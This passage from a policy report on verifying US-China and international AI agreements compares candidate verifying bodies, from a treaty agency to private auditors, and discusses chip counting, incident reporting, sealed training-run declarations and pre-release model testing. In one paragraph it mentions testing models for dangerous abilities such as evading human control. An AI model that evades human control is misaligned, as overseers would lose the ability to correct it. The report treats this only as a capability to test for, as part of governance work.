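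Kozyulin is largely right about the use of AI, because no agency could find every copy of a model once its developer has published the weights. Training a leading model would be easier to monitor. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that it needs a great many specialised chips, which inspectors can count, and that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. An agency could track chips without tracking every copy of a model, just as the IAEA tracks uranium without trying to control what people know about physics.

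This answer will weaken over time. China is building its own chip industry, and Kaplan's figures show that leading models need less compute than outsiders had thought. If these trends continue, the sceptics may be right about training too by the time governments agree on an agency.

### Four promises, different checkers

The table compares the candidates as they stand in December 2026. The last column on independence names the tests that each would find hardest.

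| Body | Mandate and access | Skill | Hardest tests of independence | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty agency | Whatever members grant, including surprise visits | Would have to recruit | Staff, jurisdiction, supply | Years |
| Joint US-Chinese office | Whatever the two agree | High | Money, staff, information | Months |
| IAEA | Nuclear inspections only | Strong on inspection, weak on AI | Jurisdiction, supply | Years, to change its statute |
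| UN scientific panel | Reports on published research | High | Information | Already working, but not as a verifier |
| WAICO | Civilian cooperation, no inspections | Not yet known | Money, staff, jurisdiction | Not designed for the job |
| National AI institutes | Mostly by developers' consent | High | Money, staff, jurisdiction | Already testing |
| Private auditors | By contract | High | Money, jurisdiction | Weeks or months |

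The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* argues that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology. It favours narrow tools such as incident reporting, testing before release and a compute threshold. These tools don't all need the same verifier, and governments could begin with the easiest.

The joint office suits a promise to warn of incidents. Its staff could agree on what counts as an incident, practise sending alerts and review cases together. They would still depend on governments to report honestly, and Harack and colleagues note that countries have often failed to do so under the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks. AI institutes in other countries could provide a check by passing on reports from victims.

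The joint office could also handle declarations of large training runs at first, if developers submitted them as sealed fingerprints that neither government could read. Cloud companies could confirm that the declared runs took place, and auditors could examine a random sample. Once the agreement covered data centres in Malaysia or the Gulf, the host countries would want a say, so a small international secretariat would make more sense than an office run by two governments.

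National institutes are the best choice for testing models before release, since they already do it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks that sharing ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control, could be one of the most valuable results of US-China talks. The American and Chinese institutes could start by running the same tests on the same open model and comparing scores. For closed models, each could write secret questions, and a third country's institute, such as Singapore's, could run them in sealed hardware. China would first have to give one of its institutions the authority to test companies' models.

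A ban on training runs above a compute threshold needs a new agency to verify it. A joint office would deadlock over the first serious accusation, national institutes would not expose their own governments, and auditors could not search for hidden sites. The new agency could save some time by taking over equipment that the joint office had already tested. But MIRI's draft gives governments 120 days to bring their chips under monitoring, while the Oxford team allows five years of serious effort to make data centres verifiable. An agency created in a hurry would have to start by counting chips, installing cameras and posting inspectors at data centres.
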